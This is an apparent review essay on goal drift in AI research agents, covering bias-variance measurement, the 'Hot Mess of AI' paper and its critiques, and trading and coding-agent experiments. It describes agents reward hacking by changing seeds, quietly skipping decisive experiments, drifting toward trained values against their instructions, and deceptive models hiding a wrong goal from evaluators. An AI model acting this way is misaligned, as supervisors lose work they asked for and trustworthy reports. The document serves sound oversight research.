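# Directional biases in how AI research agents reinterpret open-ended goals

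## What it means for a research agent to reinterpret its goal

A research agent is a language model with tools that plans, runs and writes up research over many steps with little human input. Its tools are mostly ordinary ones, such as a code editor, web search and a queue of processors for training and testing other models. Some of the goals people give these agents are exact, such as making a training script reach a certain accuracy in less time. Others are open-ended, so the agent has to choose the questions, the methods and what counts as success. Anyone carrying out an open-ended goal first has to make it specific. An agent does this repeatedly over days of work, whenever it picks an experiment or accepts a result as good enough.

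An agent's *working goal* is the goal its choices serve at a given point, which may differ from the one in its instructions. *Goal drift* occurs when the working goal moves away from the assigned one during a run. Drift is *random wandering* if it varies from run to run and roughly averages out, and a *directional bias* if it has a consistent direction when averaged over many comparable runs. Possible directional biases in research agents include drift toward the values the model acquired in training, smaller questions, familiar methods, high scores, impressive-looking results, and work that makes AI systems more capable.

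All of this describes behaviour. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions, and makes no claims about the agent's internal states. The working goal is behavioural in the same sense. If an agent's working goal has become a high benchmark score, its choices make sense as a pursuit of that score, whether or not the model "wants" anything.

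### From a score to an open question

The simplest research loop needs little interpretation, because a human decides what success means before the first run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that follows a program called AutoResearch. The agent proposes a change to a training script, edits the script, runs it for a fixed number of minutes and reads a score on validation data. It keeps the change if the score has improved and restores the old version if the score has got worse, then logs the result and starts again.

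Even so, the goal can shift. The score is a *proxy score*, a measurable number that stands in for what the researcher wants. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can raise it by changing random seeds or narrowing the validation data. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising a proxy score by means that defeat its purpose. The paper also describes a less dramatic shift in an earlier loop for robot navigation research, whose choices drifted toward refinements of the current best configuration. It gives this drift as the reason for the later design but does not quantify it.

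In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) name the parts of open-ended research that require judgment because an agent cannot do them by optimising a metric: choosing the candidate hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and recognising that an approach has failed and starting over is the right move. These choices determine what the goal means as well as how to reach it.

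### The honesty-training project

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to "find out why honesty training wears off and how to prevent it". Honesty training here means extra training that rewards a language model for giving truthful answers and admitting what it does not know. It wears off if the model goes back to giving misleading answers, perhaps after later training on something else or during a long conversation. The instruction asks for a cause and a remedy but leaves nearly everything else open.

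The agent has to choose a meaning for "wears off" before it can start work. Its builders may have already interpreted part of the goal for it. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a research agent whose problem setup requires code that demonstrates measurable performance gains. An agent with that requirement would have to find something to improve, and explaining the problem well without fixing it would not count as finished work.

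The agent then splits the goal into subtasks. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one module generates an idea, another turns it into testable hypotheses with datasets, baselines and metrics, and a third turns those into a step-by-step plan for a coding agent. Each hand-off is meant to restate the goal in more concrete terms, but by the time the plan reaches the coding agent, "honesty" may have become an accuracy figure on a named dataset. A subtask can also displace the goal it was meant to serve. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) define drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, through actions that may each be locally reasonable. In their example, an agent's first search on a film identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but the agent then runs three more searches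 on the same film.

When jobs crash or cost too much, the agent substitutes a smaller model or a shorter run. It then judges the results, and later work builds on that judgment. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tests one hypothesis at a time, compares each result with the current best, and relies on a written research log as its main memory between sessions. It must read the log before it starts again. If an entry in the honesty project records "honesty retained" when the agent measured only a benchmark score, the agent will treat that entry as fact in the next session.

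Then the agent chooses what to do next. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, describe the research loop with two equations, which in shorter notation are:

$$h_{t+1} = U(h_t, x_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = D(h_{t+1}, G)$$

Here $h_t$ is the set of hypotheses at step $t$, $x_t$ is the new evidence, and $U$ is the rule the agent uses to revise its hypotheses in light of that evidence. The agent then uses the rule $D$ to pick $a_{t+1}$, the next search or experiment, given the research goal $G$. The goal enters only through $D$, and the equation treats it as a constant. If the goal drifts, it should instead be written $G_t$. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent asked to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models ended up working on benchmarks for prompt engineering. Every step was locally reasonable, but by the end the diluted goal had become normal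 in the agent's working context, so reminders within that context were no longer enough to correct it.

The goal can change one last time when the agent writes up its work, and this change is easy to overlook. The agent decides which results to include and which question to present them as answering, so it can choose a question that suits the results.

Four reinterpretations of the honesty project show how different the outcomes can be.

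The agent might settle on one convenient benchmark, a public set of trick questions that runs in ten minutes, and from then on study how the score on that set falls after further training. Its answer may be correct and still cover only a small part of what the laboratory asked.

Suppose an early run shows a striking collapse in a model's honesty after brief training on poetry. The agent spends the remaining weeks repeating the run, cleaning up the plots and improving the title, without investigating what caused the collapse or how to fix it.

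A third agent notices that stronger models seem to stay honest longer. It improves the training recipe in general and delivers a better model, but doesn't explain why honesty training wears off.

The fourth reinterpretation leaves fewer traces. The most direct experiment would be to train a model to deceive, apply honesty training, and watch how the deception returns. But the agent's own developer trained it not to produce deceptive material. A preference or habit that comes from training rather than from the current instructions is a *trained disposition*. An agent with this disposition might fill its plan with literature reviews and comparisons of existing models and never propose the decisive test. Each step would be defensible, so a supervisor who searched the log for a wrong one would not find it. The omission would be drift through inaction, which Arike and colleagues distinguish from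 drift through action.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) offers another way to divide such cases. In *binding drift*, the goal and the thing it refers to are both still present but no longer connected. In *commitment drift*, the goal is absent from later contexts. The convenient benchmark fits binding drift fairly well, since the word "honesty" still appears in every plan but now refers to a test score. The agent that polishes its poetry result has lost "how to prevent it", which is closer to commitment drift. Repeating the original instruction periodically might restore a forgotten half of the goal, but it would probably do little for an agent that already takes the benchmark to be what the instruction means.

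### Refinement, drift and incompetence

A vague goal needs to be made more specific, and a supervisor who delegates one expects the agent to do that. Suppose the agent finds that after further training the model still answers factual questions truthfully but overstates its certainty, so the agent narrows the project to overconfidence. This is legitimate refinement because the evidence bears on the original question and the supervisor would presumably accept the change on seeing the reason. It is drift if the agent narrows the project to overconfidence because it happens to have a script that measures it, even though the new project may look exactly the same.

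Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish reformulation that accumulated evidence supports from reformulation that merely fits the direction in which the agent was already searching. They propose that the agent keep a record of the original question, the current hypotheses and the evidence for and against them. Software would flag any search or experiment whose similarity to the original question falls below a threshold, and a revised question would need an evidence-based justification and explicit confirmation. The proposal comes from a position paper that reports no trials. Requiring a justification seems right, but the similarity check looks weak for the cases that matter here. An experiment on a convenient honesty benchmark would pass because its wording is very close to the original question, while a useful experiment on how models forget foreign vocabulary might be flagged.

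An agent's outputs alone often don't show why it changed its priorities. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe a planning system that reorders its priorities. It may have done so because new intelligence came in or because it misread the commander's intent, and the observable result is the same. They found several candidate measures of goal drift in the literature, all at an early stage and none standard. The difficulty comes from letting an agent break a goal into subgoals and adapt them, which research agents also do all the time.

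An agent can also fail through incompetence, without having replaced the assigned goal, if it writes a faulty evaluation script or misreads a graph. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that collects and summarises papers while its hypotheses stay the same whatever the papers contain. That agent is still doing the work its supervisor assigned, but doing it badly. A rough way to tell the difference is to imagine the same agent with more skill. The incompetent agent would make progress on why honesty training wears off, while the agent that had drifted would produce a better benchmark study.

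A baseline can make this distinction measurable. Arike and colleagues used a simulated trading task and scored drift as an agent's shortfall against its own behaviour without competing pressures. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into investments that fit its goal in the undisturbed run, and 60% under pressure, the drift score is 0.2. Ordinary clumsiness affects both runs, so it largely drops out of the score. But any lean the agent has from the start largely drops out too. For example, a trained aversion to deception experiments would also shape the undisturbed run, so the subtraction would hide it.

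Incompetence can also contribute to drift. An agent may turn to the easy benchmark because it cannot get the harder experiment to work, and if many agents find the same experiments hard, they will drift in the same direction. So a directional bias does not imply a motive. *Research sabotage* (deliberately making research fail or mislead) and *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability) do imply intent, but everything in the honesty example could happen without either. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes all of these harder to study because it may change how the model behaves.

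### Why a predictable lean matters to a supervisor

The more a supervisor delegates, the more room an agent has to reinterpret its goal. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates the automation of research tasks from 0 to 5. At level 4, "Leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the research phases from the same taxonomy (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) to classify what the company's coding agents do. As of August, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's agents therefore have limited scope for the broadest kind of reinterpretation for now, but those that design experiments and analyse results can still narrow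 a question that a human chose.

A supervisor at level 4 sees plans, progress reports and a final paper. In the honesty project, the agent might propose a benchmark in its first report, which is sensible because it has to measure something. In the second report it extends the benchmark to four models, in the third it finds that the learning rate affects the score, and in the fourth it presents a learning rate that keeps the score high. Each report follows from the one before, so a supervisor who compares neighbouring reports will approve all four. The supervisor would have to compare the fourth report with the original request to see that the project no longer investigates the cause. Shen and colleagues similarly note that execution can depart from a good plan, and that a check at the end may find this only after the agent has done most of the work. The problem is worse in research because,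 as Wang and colleagues note, feedback is sparse and late compared with the immediate pass or fail of a software test.

Directional bias matters more when a laboratory runs fifty agents on related questions. If the agents reinterpret their goals in random directions, some will probably still attempt the deception experiment, and the supervisor will see from the differences among their reports that something is wrong. If they share a bias, all fifty may skip that experiment and produce reports that agree, which a reader could easily mistake for confirmation. The research programme would then have moved toward benchmark studies, or toward general model improvement, without anyone deciding that it should.

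A supervisor can also prepare for a predictable bias. If agents tend to settle on convenient benchmarks, the laboratory can require a second, unrelated measure of honesty. If agents avoid deception experiments, it can reserve part of the budget for those experiments or have a person design them. Some builders already take precautions like these. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes prompts for checking whether an agent is stuck in an "attractor task", such as repeatedly changing the seeds or settings of one method, and whether it has a long-term plan or only reacts to its latest results. Zhang and colleagues make the agent write down a prediction and the result that would falsify it before each experiment, and the agent cannot edit either one afterwards. They also send decisions about the direction of the research, including the next experiment, to a separate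 component that holds one researcher's preferences.

These corrections have built-in limits. Fixing a prediction in advance prevents the agent from redefining success afterward, but it cannot prevent the agent from choosing a timid question, because that choice comes before the prediction. A component built on one researcher's taste will pass on that researcher's blind spots. A supervisor who corrects for a lean that the agents do not have will introduce one. Anticipating a lean therefore depends on knowing that it exists, which way it points, and whether it persists from one model to the next, which requires a statistical comparison of many similar runs.

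## How to tell a directional bias from random wandering

The standard way to separate the two kinds of drift is to split error into a part that repeats from run to run and a part that varies. Suppose a laboratory gives many agents the same goal and describes where each run ended with a single number $X$, such as the percentage of its experiments that investigate why honesty training wears off. If the laboratory wanted that number to be $y$, the mean squared error is

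$$E[(X-y)^2] = (E[X]-y)^2 + E\big[(X-E[X])^2\big]$$

where $E$ is the average over runs. The term $(E[X]-y)^2$ is the squared bias, which depends on how far the average run ended from the target. The remaining term is the variance, which depends on how far individual runs ended from the average run. To derive this, write $X-y$ as $(X-E[X])+(E[X]-y)$ and square it. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average cancel out. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give the same formula for a model's predictions, with an extra term for noise in the data that no predictor could remove.

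Suppose the laboratory wants half of the experiments to investigate the cause and half to investigate remedies. Four agents of one kind devote 20%, 35%, 65% and 80% of their experiments to the cause. Four agents of another kind devote 22%, 26%, 27% and 31%. Both groups have a mean squared error of 562.5, which is a typical miss of about 24 percentage points. But the first group averages exactly 50%, so all of its error is variance. The second group averages 26.5%, and 552.25 of its 562.5 is squared bias.

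With the randomly wandering agent, most individual projects are lopsided, but the programme as a whole does what the laboratory asked, and more runs would bring it closer to that request. With the biased agent, the programme gives the cause about half the attention it should get. More runs would repeat the neglect, so the laboratory would have to change the instructions, the agent or the division of labour.

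### A small lean over many decisions

A toy model with invented numbers shows how a bias can be too small to notice in any one decision and still dominate a long project. Zero represents the project the laboratory asked for, and positive numbers represent movement toward a convenient benchmark. Each decision shifts the project by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, about 54% of decisions move the project toward the benchmark and 46% move it away, a difference that someone reading the log would probably miss.

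If the decisions are independent, their averages and variances both add up, so after $n$ decisions the bias is $0.02n$ and the standard deviation across runs is $0.2\sqrt{n}$.

| Decisions | Average drift | Standard deviation across runs | Variance as a share of mean squared error | Runs that end on the benchmark side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 1 | 80% | 69% |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 84% |
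| 400 | 8 | 4 | 20% | 98% |

The accumulated bias equals the typical size of the accumulated noise after $(0.2/0.02)^2 = 100$ decisions. If an evaluation stops at 25 decisions, three runs in ten will have moved away from the benchmark, and its designers might reasonably conclude that the agent wanders randomly. After 400 decisions, almost all of the same agent's runs will have moved toward the benchmark.

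Repeated runs can reveal the bias sooner. If the laboratory averages 16 independent runs at step 100, the noise in the average falls to $2/\sqrt{16} = 0.5$ while the bias stays at 2. In this model the ratio of bias to noise for $R$ runs of $n$ decisions is $0.1\sqrt{nR}$, so 16 runs of 25 decisions provide as much evidence as one run of 400. This equivalence depends on the bias being the same early and late in a project. Short runs won't show a bias that appears only after the agent has built up a long history.

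Real decisions are also not independent, since a benchmark chosen in the first week affects most of what follows. Suppose each shift has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. The standard deviation of the total shift after 100 decisions is then about 3.4 instead of 2, and the accumulated bias does not equal the standard deviation until about step 300.

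In the extreme case, each run starts with its own random lean and keeps it. The spread between runs then grows in proportion to $n$, as the bias does, so longer runs don't make the two easier to distinguish. A single run of this kind looks like a directional bias because it moves steadily one way, and only comparison with other runs can show that the direction was an accident. A case study of one long project can therefore show that the goal drifted, but it is weak evidence that agents of that kind tend to drift that way.

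Correlation between runs is worse because it makes averaging less effective. Sixteen agents that start from the same survey paper, or share a research log, provide less evidence than sixteen independent ones. If the final positions of any two runs have a correlation of 0.25, the noise in the 16-run average at step 100 is about 1.1 instead of 0.5, and adding more runs cannot bring it below 1.

Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually accumulates over a trajectory unless something actively corrects it. In the toy model, correction limits both the average drift and the spread. If the agent moves 5% of the way back to the original request at every decision, the drift levels off at 0.4 and the spread at about 0.64.

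### Four comparisons

The most basic test is to rerun the same task and see whether the runs move in the same direction. The reruns should vary in details that ought not to matter, or else the effect of one wording will look like a property of the agent. In their trading simulation, Arike and colleagues used 20 random seeds, which determined the news articles and emails that the agent received. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question, because their estimates of bias and variance settled at about that number. Even then, only the averages over a whole set of questions were reliably stable. Thirty runs of a research project that lasts several days would also cost far more than thirty runs of a multiple-choice question.

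The scoring rule has to keep the sign of the drift. Arike and colleagues compute a score for each pair of runs, set it to zero if the agent kept to its assigned goal more closely than in the baseline run, and then average. This suits their purpose of measuring movement away from the goal. But an agent that only wanders would also get a positive average, because its negative scores are set to zero and no longer cancel the positive ones. With normally distributed noise, the spurious drift is about 0.4 standard deviations. That hardly matters if the measured drift is large, but it could account for all of a small drift.

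Reruns can establish that an agent leans a certain way on a certain task, but they leave open whether it prefers that direction or just follows instructions loosely. Reversing the assigned goal helps to separate these. The experimenter assigns goal A and measures drift toward B, then assigns B and measures drift toward A. As a rough approximation,

$$d_{A \to B} = s + p, \qquad d_{B \to A} = s - p$$

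where $s$ is the agent's general tendency to leave whatever goal it has and $p$ is its preference for B over A. If the two drifts are 0.6 and 0.2, then $s$ is 0.4 and $p$ is 0.2. Equal drifts would mean no preference, however large they were.

Arike and colleagues reversed their two goals, profit and low emissions, in this way. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller version in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents an instruction file that favoured one value over another, such as convenience over security, and then 12 programming tasks in random order. They assigned each value in turn, with and without comments in the code that argued for the opposing value. This made four conditions for each pair of values, and they ran each condition ten times on each of three models. Comparing the conditions with and without comments for the same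 assigned value isolates the effect of the comments, and comparing the two conditions with comments measures the preference between the values. Both studies found an asymmetry between the opposing goals or values.

The reversal is a fair test only if the pressure is equally strong in both directions and the two goals are equally easy to carry out. If the comments on one side were more persuasive, the results would be asymmetric even if the agent had no preference. The unpressured conditions help check whether one goal is harder, since an agent that breaks its instructions when nobody argues against them may just be failing at the task. Saebo and colleagues scored violations by matching patterns in the code and separately asked another language model to look for violations that the agent had openly intended.

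In the honesty project, researchers could tell half of the agents to explain why honesty training wears off without trying to improve it, and tell the other half to improve it without spending time on explanation. If both groups deliver better benchmark scores and thin explanations, the agents are biased toward improving scores regardless of the instruction. If each group strays into the other's task about equally, the agents are probably careless with instructions.

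Another comparison changes the model but keeps the task, tools and surrounding software the same. If the lean disappears, it probably came from the first model's training. If it persists, the cause could be something that stayed the same, such as a tool that makes one benchmark easy to run, or something the models have in common. Hägele and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models tend to make correlated errors, even across providers, so five models that lean the same way are weaker evidence about the task than they appear to be.

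Agents can also be compared with human researchers, who also choose convenient benchmarks and stop at publishable results. An agent that does the same may have a bias that any researcher would have under the same deadline and budget. The laboratory would still want to correct for that bias, but would have no reason to expect that replacing the agents with people would help. The comparison requires people with the same instructions, computing budget and access to earlier work as the agents, and enough of them to estimate an average. Even 16 independent human projects on one question would be a large undertaking.

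### What to measure the drift from

All of these calculations assume a target because, as Hägele and colleagues write, "bias is only defined relative to a target". The example with eight agents stipulated a target of 50%. If the target had been 26.5%, the second group would have had no bias and the first group would have had a bias of 23.5 points, although no agent had done anything differently.

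An open-ended goal has no such target. Two competent researchers could take the honesty project in different directions without either drifting. Variance is easier to measure because it requires only the runs themselves. An evaluator can tell that fifty agents produced very similar projects without knowing which project they should have produced.

Several reference points can substitute for a correct path. An undisturbed baseline run contains any bias the agent has from the start. Comparing a run with its own first plan is convenient, but it misses any reinterpretation that happened when the agent wrote the plan. The average project of human researchers would include their habits. The supervisor could also write down a range of acceptable projects in advance and count only what falls outside it as drift. This seems closest to what a supervisor cares about, though it can penalise a good idea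 that the supervisor did not foresee.

Goal reversal partly avoids the problem. It compares two groups of runs with each other, so it can detect a preference without anyone knowing the ideal project. But it needs a goal with a natural counterpart. Explanation and improvement are easy to reverse, but "study honesty" has no obvious reverse.

Agents that consistently move in the same direction may also be refining the goal legitimately. If the evidence points to overconfidence, good agents should all end up studying it, which would look like a bias across reruns. A laboratory could check by planting early results that point to overconfidence for half of the agents and to forgetting for the other half. Agents that follow the evidence would split into two groups, while strongly biased agents would all study the same topic regardless of the results they saw.

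The experimenter should also choose the direction to test before looking at the runs. Research projects differ in many ways, and someone who checks 20 directions at the usual 5% significance level should expect one to look like a bias by chance.

### *The Hot Mess of AI*

The 2026 paper by Hägele and colleagues is the most direct attempt to measure whether AI failures are systematic or random. It builds on a blog post by one of its co-authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), for which 11 people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models, some judging intelligence and others coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. That survey has little bearing on research agents because it recorded people's opinions, whereas the 2026 paper measures what models do.

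Its main measure is *error-incoherence*, the share of total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A score of 0 means a model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average. The experimenters kept each model fixed and varied the random sampling of its answers. For GPQA and MMLU, two multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten sets of examples and three samples for each. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, agents could exchange up to 250 messages in at most an hour, and unit tests checked their code. The experimenters also asked models about safety-related behaviour, such as whether they would accept being shut down. The work dates from summer 2025 and mainly tested Claude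 Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the experimenters split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both halves. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the paper describes the second trend as noisy. The experimenters also trained small models, of 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. In these models, increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance.

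One experiment reproduces the toy model's averaging with real answers. The experimenters collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change.

Hägele and colleagues' main result, however, was that variance made up a larger share of the error as runs got longer, whereas in the toy model its share shrinks. The toy model assumes a constant lean at every step, but these tasks may not have one, or the fixed target may limit it. Their result is a good reason not to assume that a long run must have a direction.

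High error-incoherence is weaker evidence that the failures have no direction, because rare failures can produce a high score even when they are all alike. For a single unit test that an agent passes in a fraction $q$ of its runs, the squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, so error-incoherence, the variance's share of the total, is $q$. An agent that passes in 27 of 30 runs scores 0.9, even if it fails in exactly the same way in the other three. Similarly, if one research run in ten drifted far toward a convenient benchmark and the rest stayed on target, 90% of the mean squared error would be variance, even though every drifting run went the same way and the average drift was not zero.

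### Criticisms and replies

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case (and the blog post is worse)*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is a ratio, so a model with tiny errors can count as highly incoherent and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best, that bias due to inability differs from bias due to a wrong goal, and that the experiments cannot support conclusions about superhuman systems. In the comments, one reader called it trivial that harder tasks produce more mistakes. Another pointed out that randomising is sometimes the best strategy, and that exploration would also count as incoherence. The point about exploration matters for research agents because a laboratory may want them to try different hypotheses.

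Sohl-Dickstein replied that parts of the accompanying blog post had been sloppy, apologised and revised it, but defended the paper. He accepted that a broken model that always gives the same answer is coherent by this definition, since the measure concerns the type of error, not the amount. He described error-incoherence's relationship with task length as extremely robust and its relationship with model intelligence as complex. Another reply from the paper's side suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and distinguished this from similarity among the errors within a single transcript. The distinction is important for research agents because every step of one run can build on the same mistaken reading of the goal, while another run is just as consistent about a different reading.

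Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM also disagreed about models that hide a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein argued that such a model's errors would show up as bias because it would reliably cause an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM had earlier answered a similar point by saying that a deceptive model could look friendly but incoherent for as long as anyone was measuring it. Both seem right to me within limits, since a bias-variance decomposition can only describe the behaviour that the test elicits.

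*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of longer and shorter attempts. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one, so the greater spread among longer attempts might reflect the questions rather than the models. The experiments don't rule this out. The explanation matters little to a supervisor who only wants to know how widely runs will differ, but it matters for extrapolating to other tasks. Open-ended research allows far more defensible conclusions than a question with four answers, so if this explanation is right, research runs should differ even more.

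*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a test for why a run went wrong. An agent may lose track of information from early in its context, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information and still choose badly. The test is to repeat the relevant information just before the decision, then give the agent a way to ask for more, and see which failures remain. The post reports no results, and its prediction that lost information explains most of the incoherence is a guess. Still, the test would be easy to apply to research agents. If restating the laboratory's request just before the agent chooses its next experiment brings the project back to that request, the agent had probably lost track of it. If the agent still chooses the benchmark, a preference or a misreading is more likely.

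### How far the tasks resemble open-ended research

SWE-bench comes closest, because the agent uses tools over many steps and its early choices affect later ones. But someone else has already chosen the problem, and the unit tests determine what counts as success. The multiple-choice tests leave even less to interpret. None of the tasks requires an agent to decide what the question means, and much of the drift in the honesty project began at that step.

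Hägele and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with clear targets, and they state that this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals. In their most open-ended experiment, they removed the answer options from the safety questions, converted the models' free-text answers into numerical vectors and measured how far the vectors spread. The spread generally grew as the models reasoned for longer. But without a target, they could not measure bias, so the experiment cannot show whether the answers leaned in any direction.

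The paper also divides bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that where the training objective is poorly specified, this gap would come to dominate the error as models improve and the other components shrink. Good research is hard to specify as a training objective because developers can reward a benchmark score or a convincing paper much more easily than a well-chosen question. If they are right, more capable research agents could wander less while leaning more consistently toward whatever their training rewarded.

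## Drift toward trained values and toward the agent's own earlier behaviour

A research agent could drift consistently toward the values its developer trained into it, or toward what it or another agent has already done on the project. The most controlled evidence on both comes from agents that trade simulated shares, write small pieces of software or decide the order of patients in a hospital queue. None of these tasks is research, but an experimenter can swap the assigned goal for its opposite, or give one agent another agent's history, far more easily in a simulation than in a project that lasts for days.

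### Profit and emissions in a simulated fund

The trading simulation of Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). The models are now dated, but later experiments reuse the design. Each agent managed the portfolio of a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else in a model's context, set its goal, which was either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it held. The agent could not do both. In one example quarter, analysts expected the polluting companies to grow by 8% to 11% a quarter and the clean ones by less than 2%.

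Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails argued for the goal the agent did not have. They never told it to change its goal. Once it had begun to drift, it also received articles that praised the fund's new direction. If $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that fit its assigned goal, the drift score for a run under this pressure and its undisturbed baseline run is

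$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}})$$

When the prompt simply stated the goal, every model drifted further from the goal of making a profit than any model did from the goal of cutting emissions. The four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for cutting emissions.

Arike and colleagues were cautious about interpreting this as a trained preference for the environment over money, although it looks like one. They emphasised that the models drifted in both directions, not only toward goals they were already inclined to follow. They also could not tell whether the gap came from the models' preferences or from subtle differences between the two sets of messages. Saebo and colleagues cite this work as preliminary evidence of a preference, which goes a little further than the original paper.

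The rough decomposition from the reversal test supports both readings. It treats drift as a general willingness to leave the assigned goal, $s$, plus or minus a preference for low emissions, $p$. Based on the published ranges, $p$ is between 0.07 and 0.34 for every model, and $s$ is between 0.38 and 0.65. If the pressure was equally strong in both directions, the models preferred low emissions, but their general willingness to leave the assigned goal accounted for more of the drift.

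Trained values may still have mattered even though agents drifted in both directions. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers commonly train into assistants. Emails that argued for profit by describing, for example, pensioners whose fund was falling short moved the agents more than blunt demands for higher returns. An agent that abandoned its emissions goal after reading such an email had drifted toward profit, but possibly because it had been trained to help people.

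All the baseline runs used a stricter prompt, which told the agent to spend its whole budget on its one goal and ignore the other, so a score from the looser prompt combines the effect of the emails with the effect of the wording. An agent with the looser prompt might have hedged between the goals, or kept some of its cash, even without the emails. Reminders to invest most of the budget appeared throughout the simulation, so unspent cash probably explains only a small part of the drift.

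The other complication is that the rule counts movement toward the assigned goal as zero, so differences of +0.1 and −0.1 give an average score of 0.05 instead of 0. In the conference version of their paper, Arike and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that such movement is harmless and was uncommon in a simulation designed to push agents away from the assigned goal. The rule can't explain the main result. To produce a score of 0.25, random variation alone would need a standard deviation of about 0.63, which is implausibly large for the difference between two shares of a budget.

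### What an explicit goal statement does

The stricter prompt told the agent that profit (or low emissions) was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the alternative. This significantly reduced drift in the pressure runs too, for every model and both goals, and nearly eliminated it when emails and articles were the only pressure. The relative improvement was greater for the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. These two had drifted furthest with the looser prompt and a profit goal (scores above 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the smaller models).

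One explanation is that the looser prompt left room for interpretation. A fund manager told only to "maximize the profits" might reasonably give some weight to an angry investor, and a more capable model may be better at noticing such considerations. On this view, much of the drift under the looser prompt came from the model interpreting its goal, partly in line with what it already valued. The explicit prompt left less room for this because the experimenters knew in advance which rival goal to exclude.

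### Coding agents with conflicting values

Saebo and colleagues applied the reversal test to newer models and a more realistic task. Their agents built features in small software projects under an instruction file that favoured one value over another. In an analytics platform, each function that sent out user records had to set a parameter for whether to anonymise them, which traded utility against privacy. In a login system, the agent chose between convenience and security when deciding whether to write the passwords of test accounts into the source code. In a payment service, the agent could favour efficiency by trusting an earlier identity check, or security by checking the user's token again before every sensitive operation.

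In the payment service, a model that prioritises security over efficiency would be expected to break efficiency instructions often when comments in the code favour security, but to break security instructions only rarely when the comments favour efficiency.

Across the three pairs of values, the models leaned as follows.

| Values in conflict | GPT-5 mini | Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
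| Utility and privacy | Strongly toward privacy | Toward privacy | Toward utility |
| Convenience and security | Toward security | Toward security | No clear lean |
| Efficiency and security | Strongly toward security | Little drift | Little drift |

GPT-5 mini's behaviour in the payment service is the clearest case. When its instructions favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security, its violation rate rose over the run and reached 100% by the ninth of the 12 tasks. The rate measured by the judge model, which counted only openly intended violations, rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the same task. The tasks came in random order, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the rise. Forgetfulness cannot explain it either, because the agent could violate this instruction only by adding a check that the file told it to leave out.

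The login system is less convincing because of how Saebo and colleagues scored it. When the instructions favoured convenience, the agent had to copy a password into the code, and leaving it out counted as a violation. An agent that forgot the instruction would then appear to prefer security. When the instructions favoured security, forgetting had no such effect, because the agent could violate them only by writing a password into the code. GPT-5 mini and Grok left out more passwords as the run went on, even without comments against including them, and the judge model did not classify these omissions as deliberate. Saebo and colleagues suggest that they may have been failures of ability. The analytics platform avoids this problem because the agent has to set the anonymisation parameter one way or the other.

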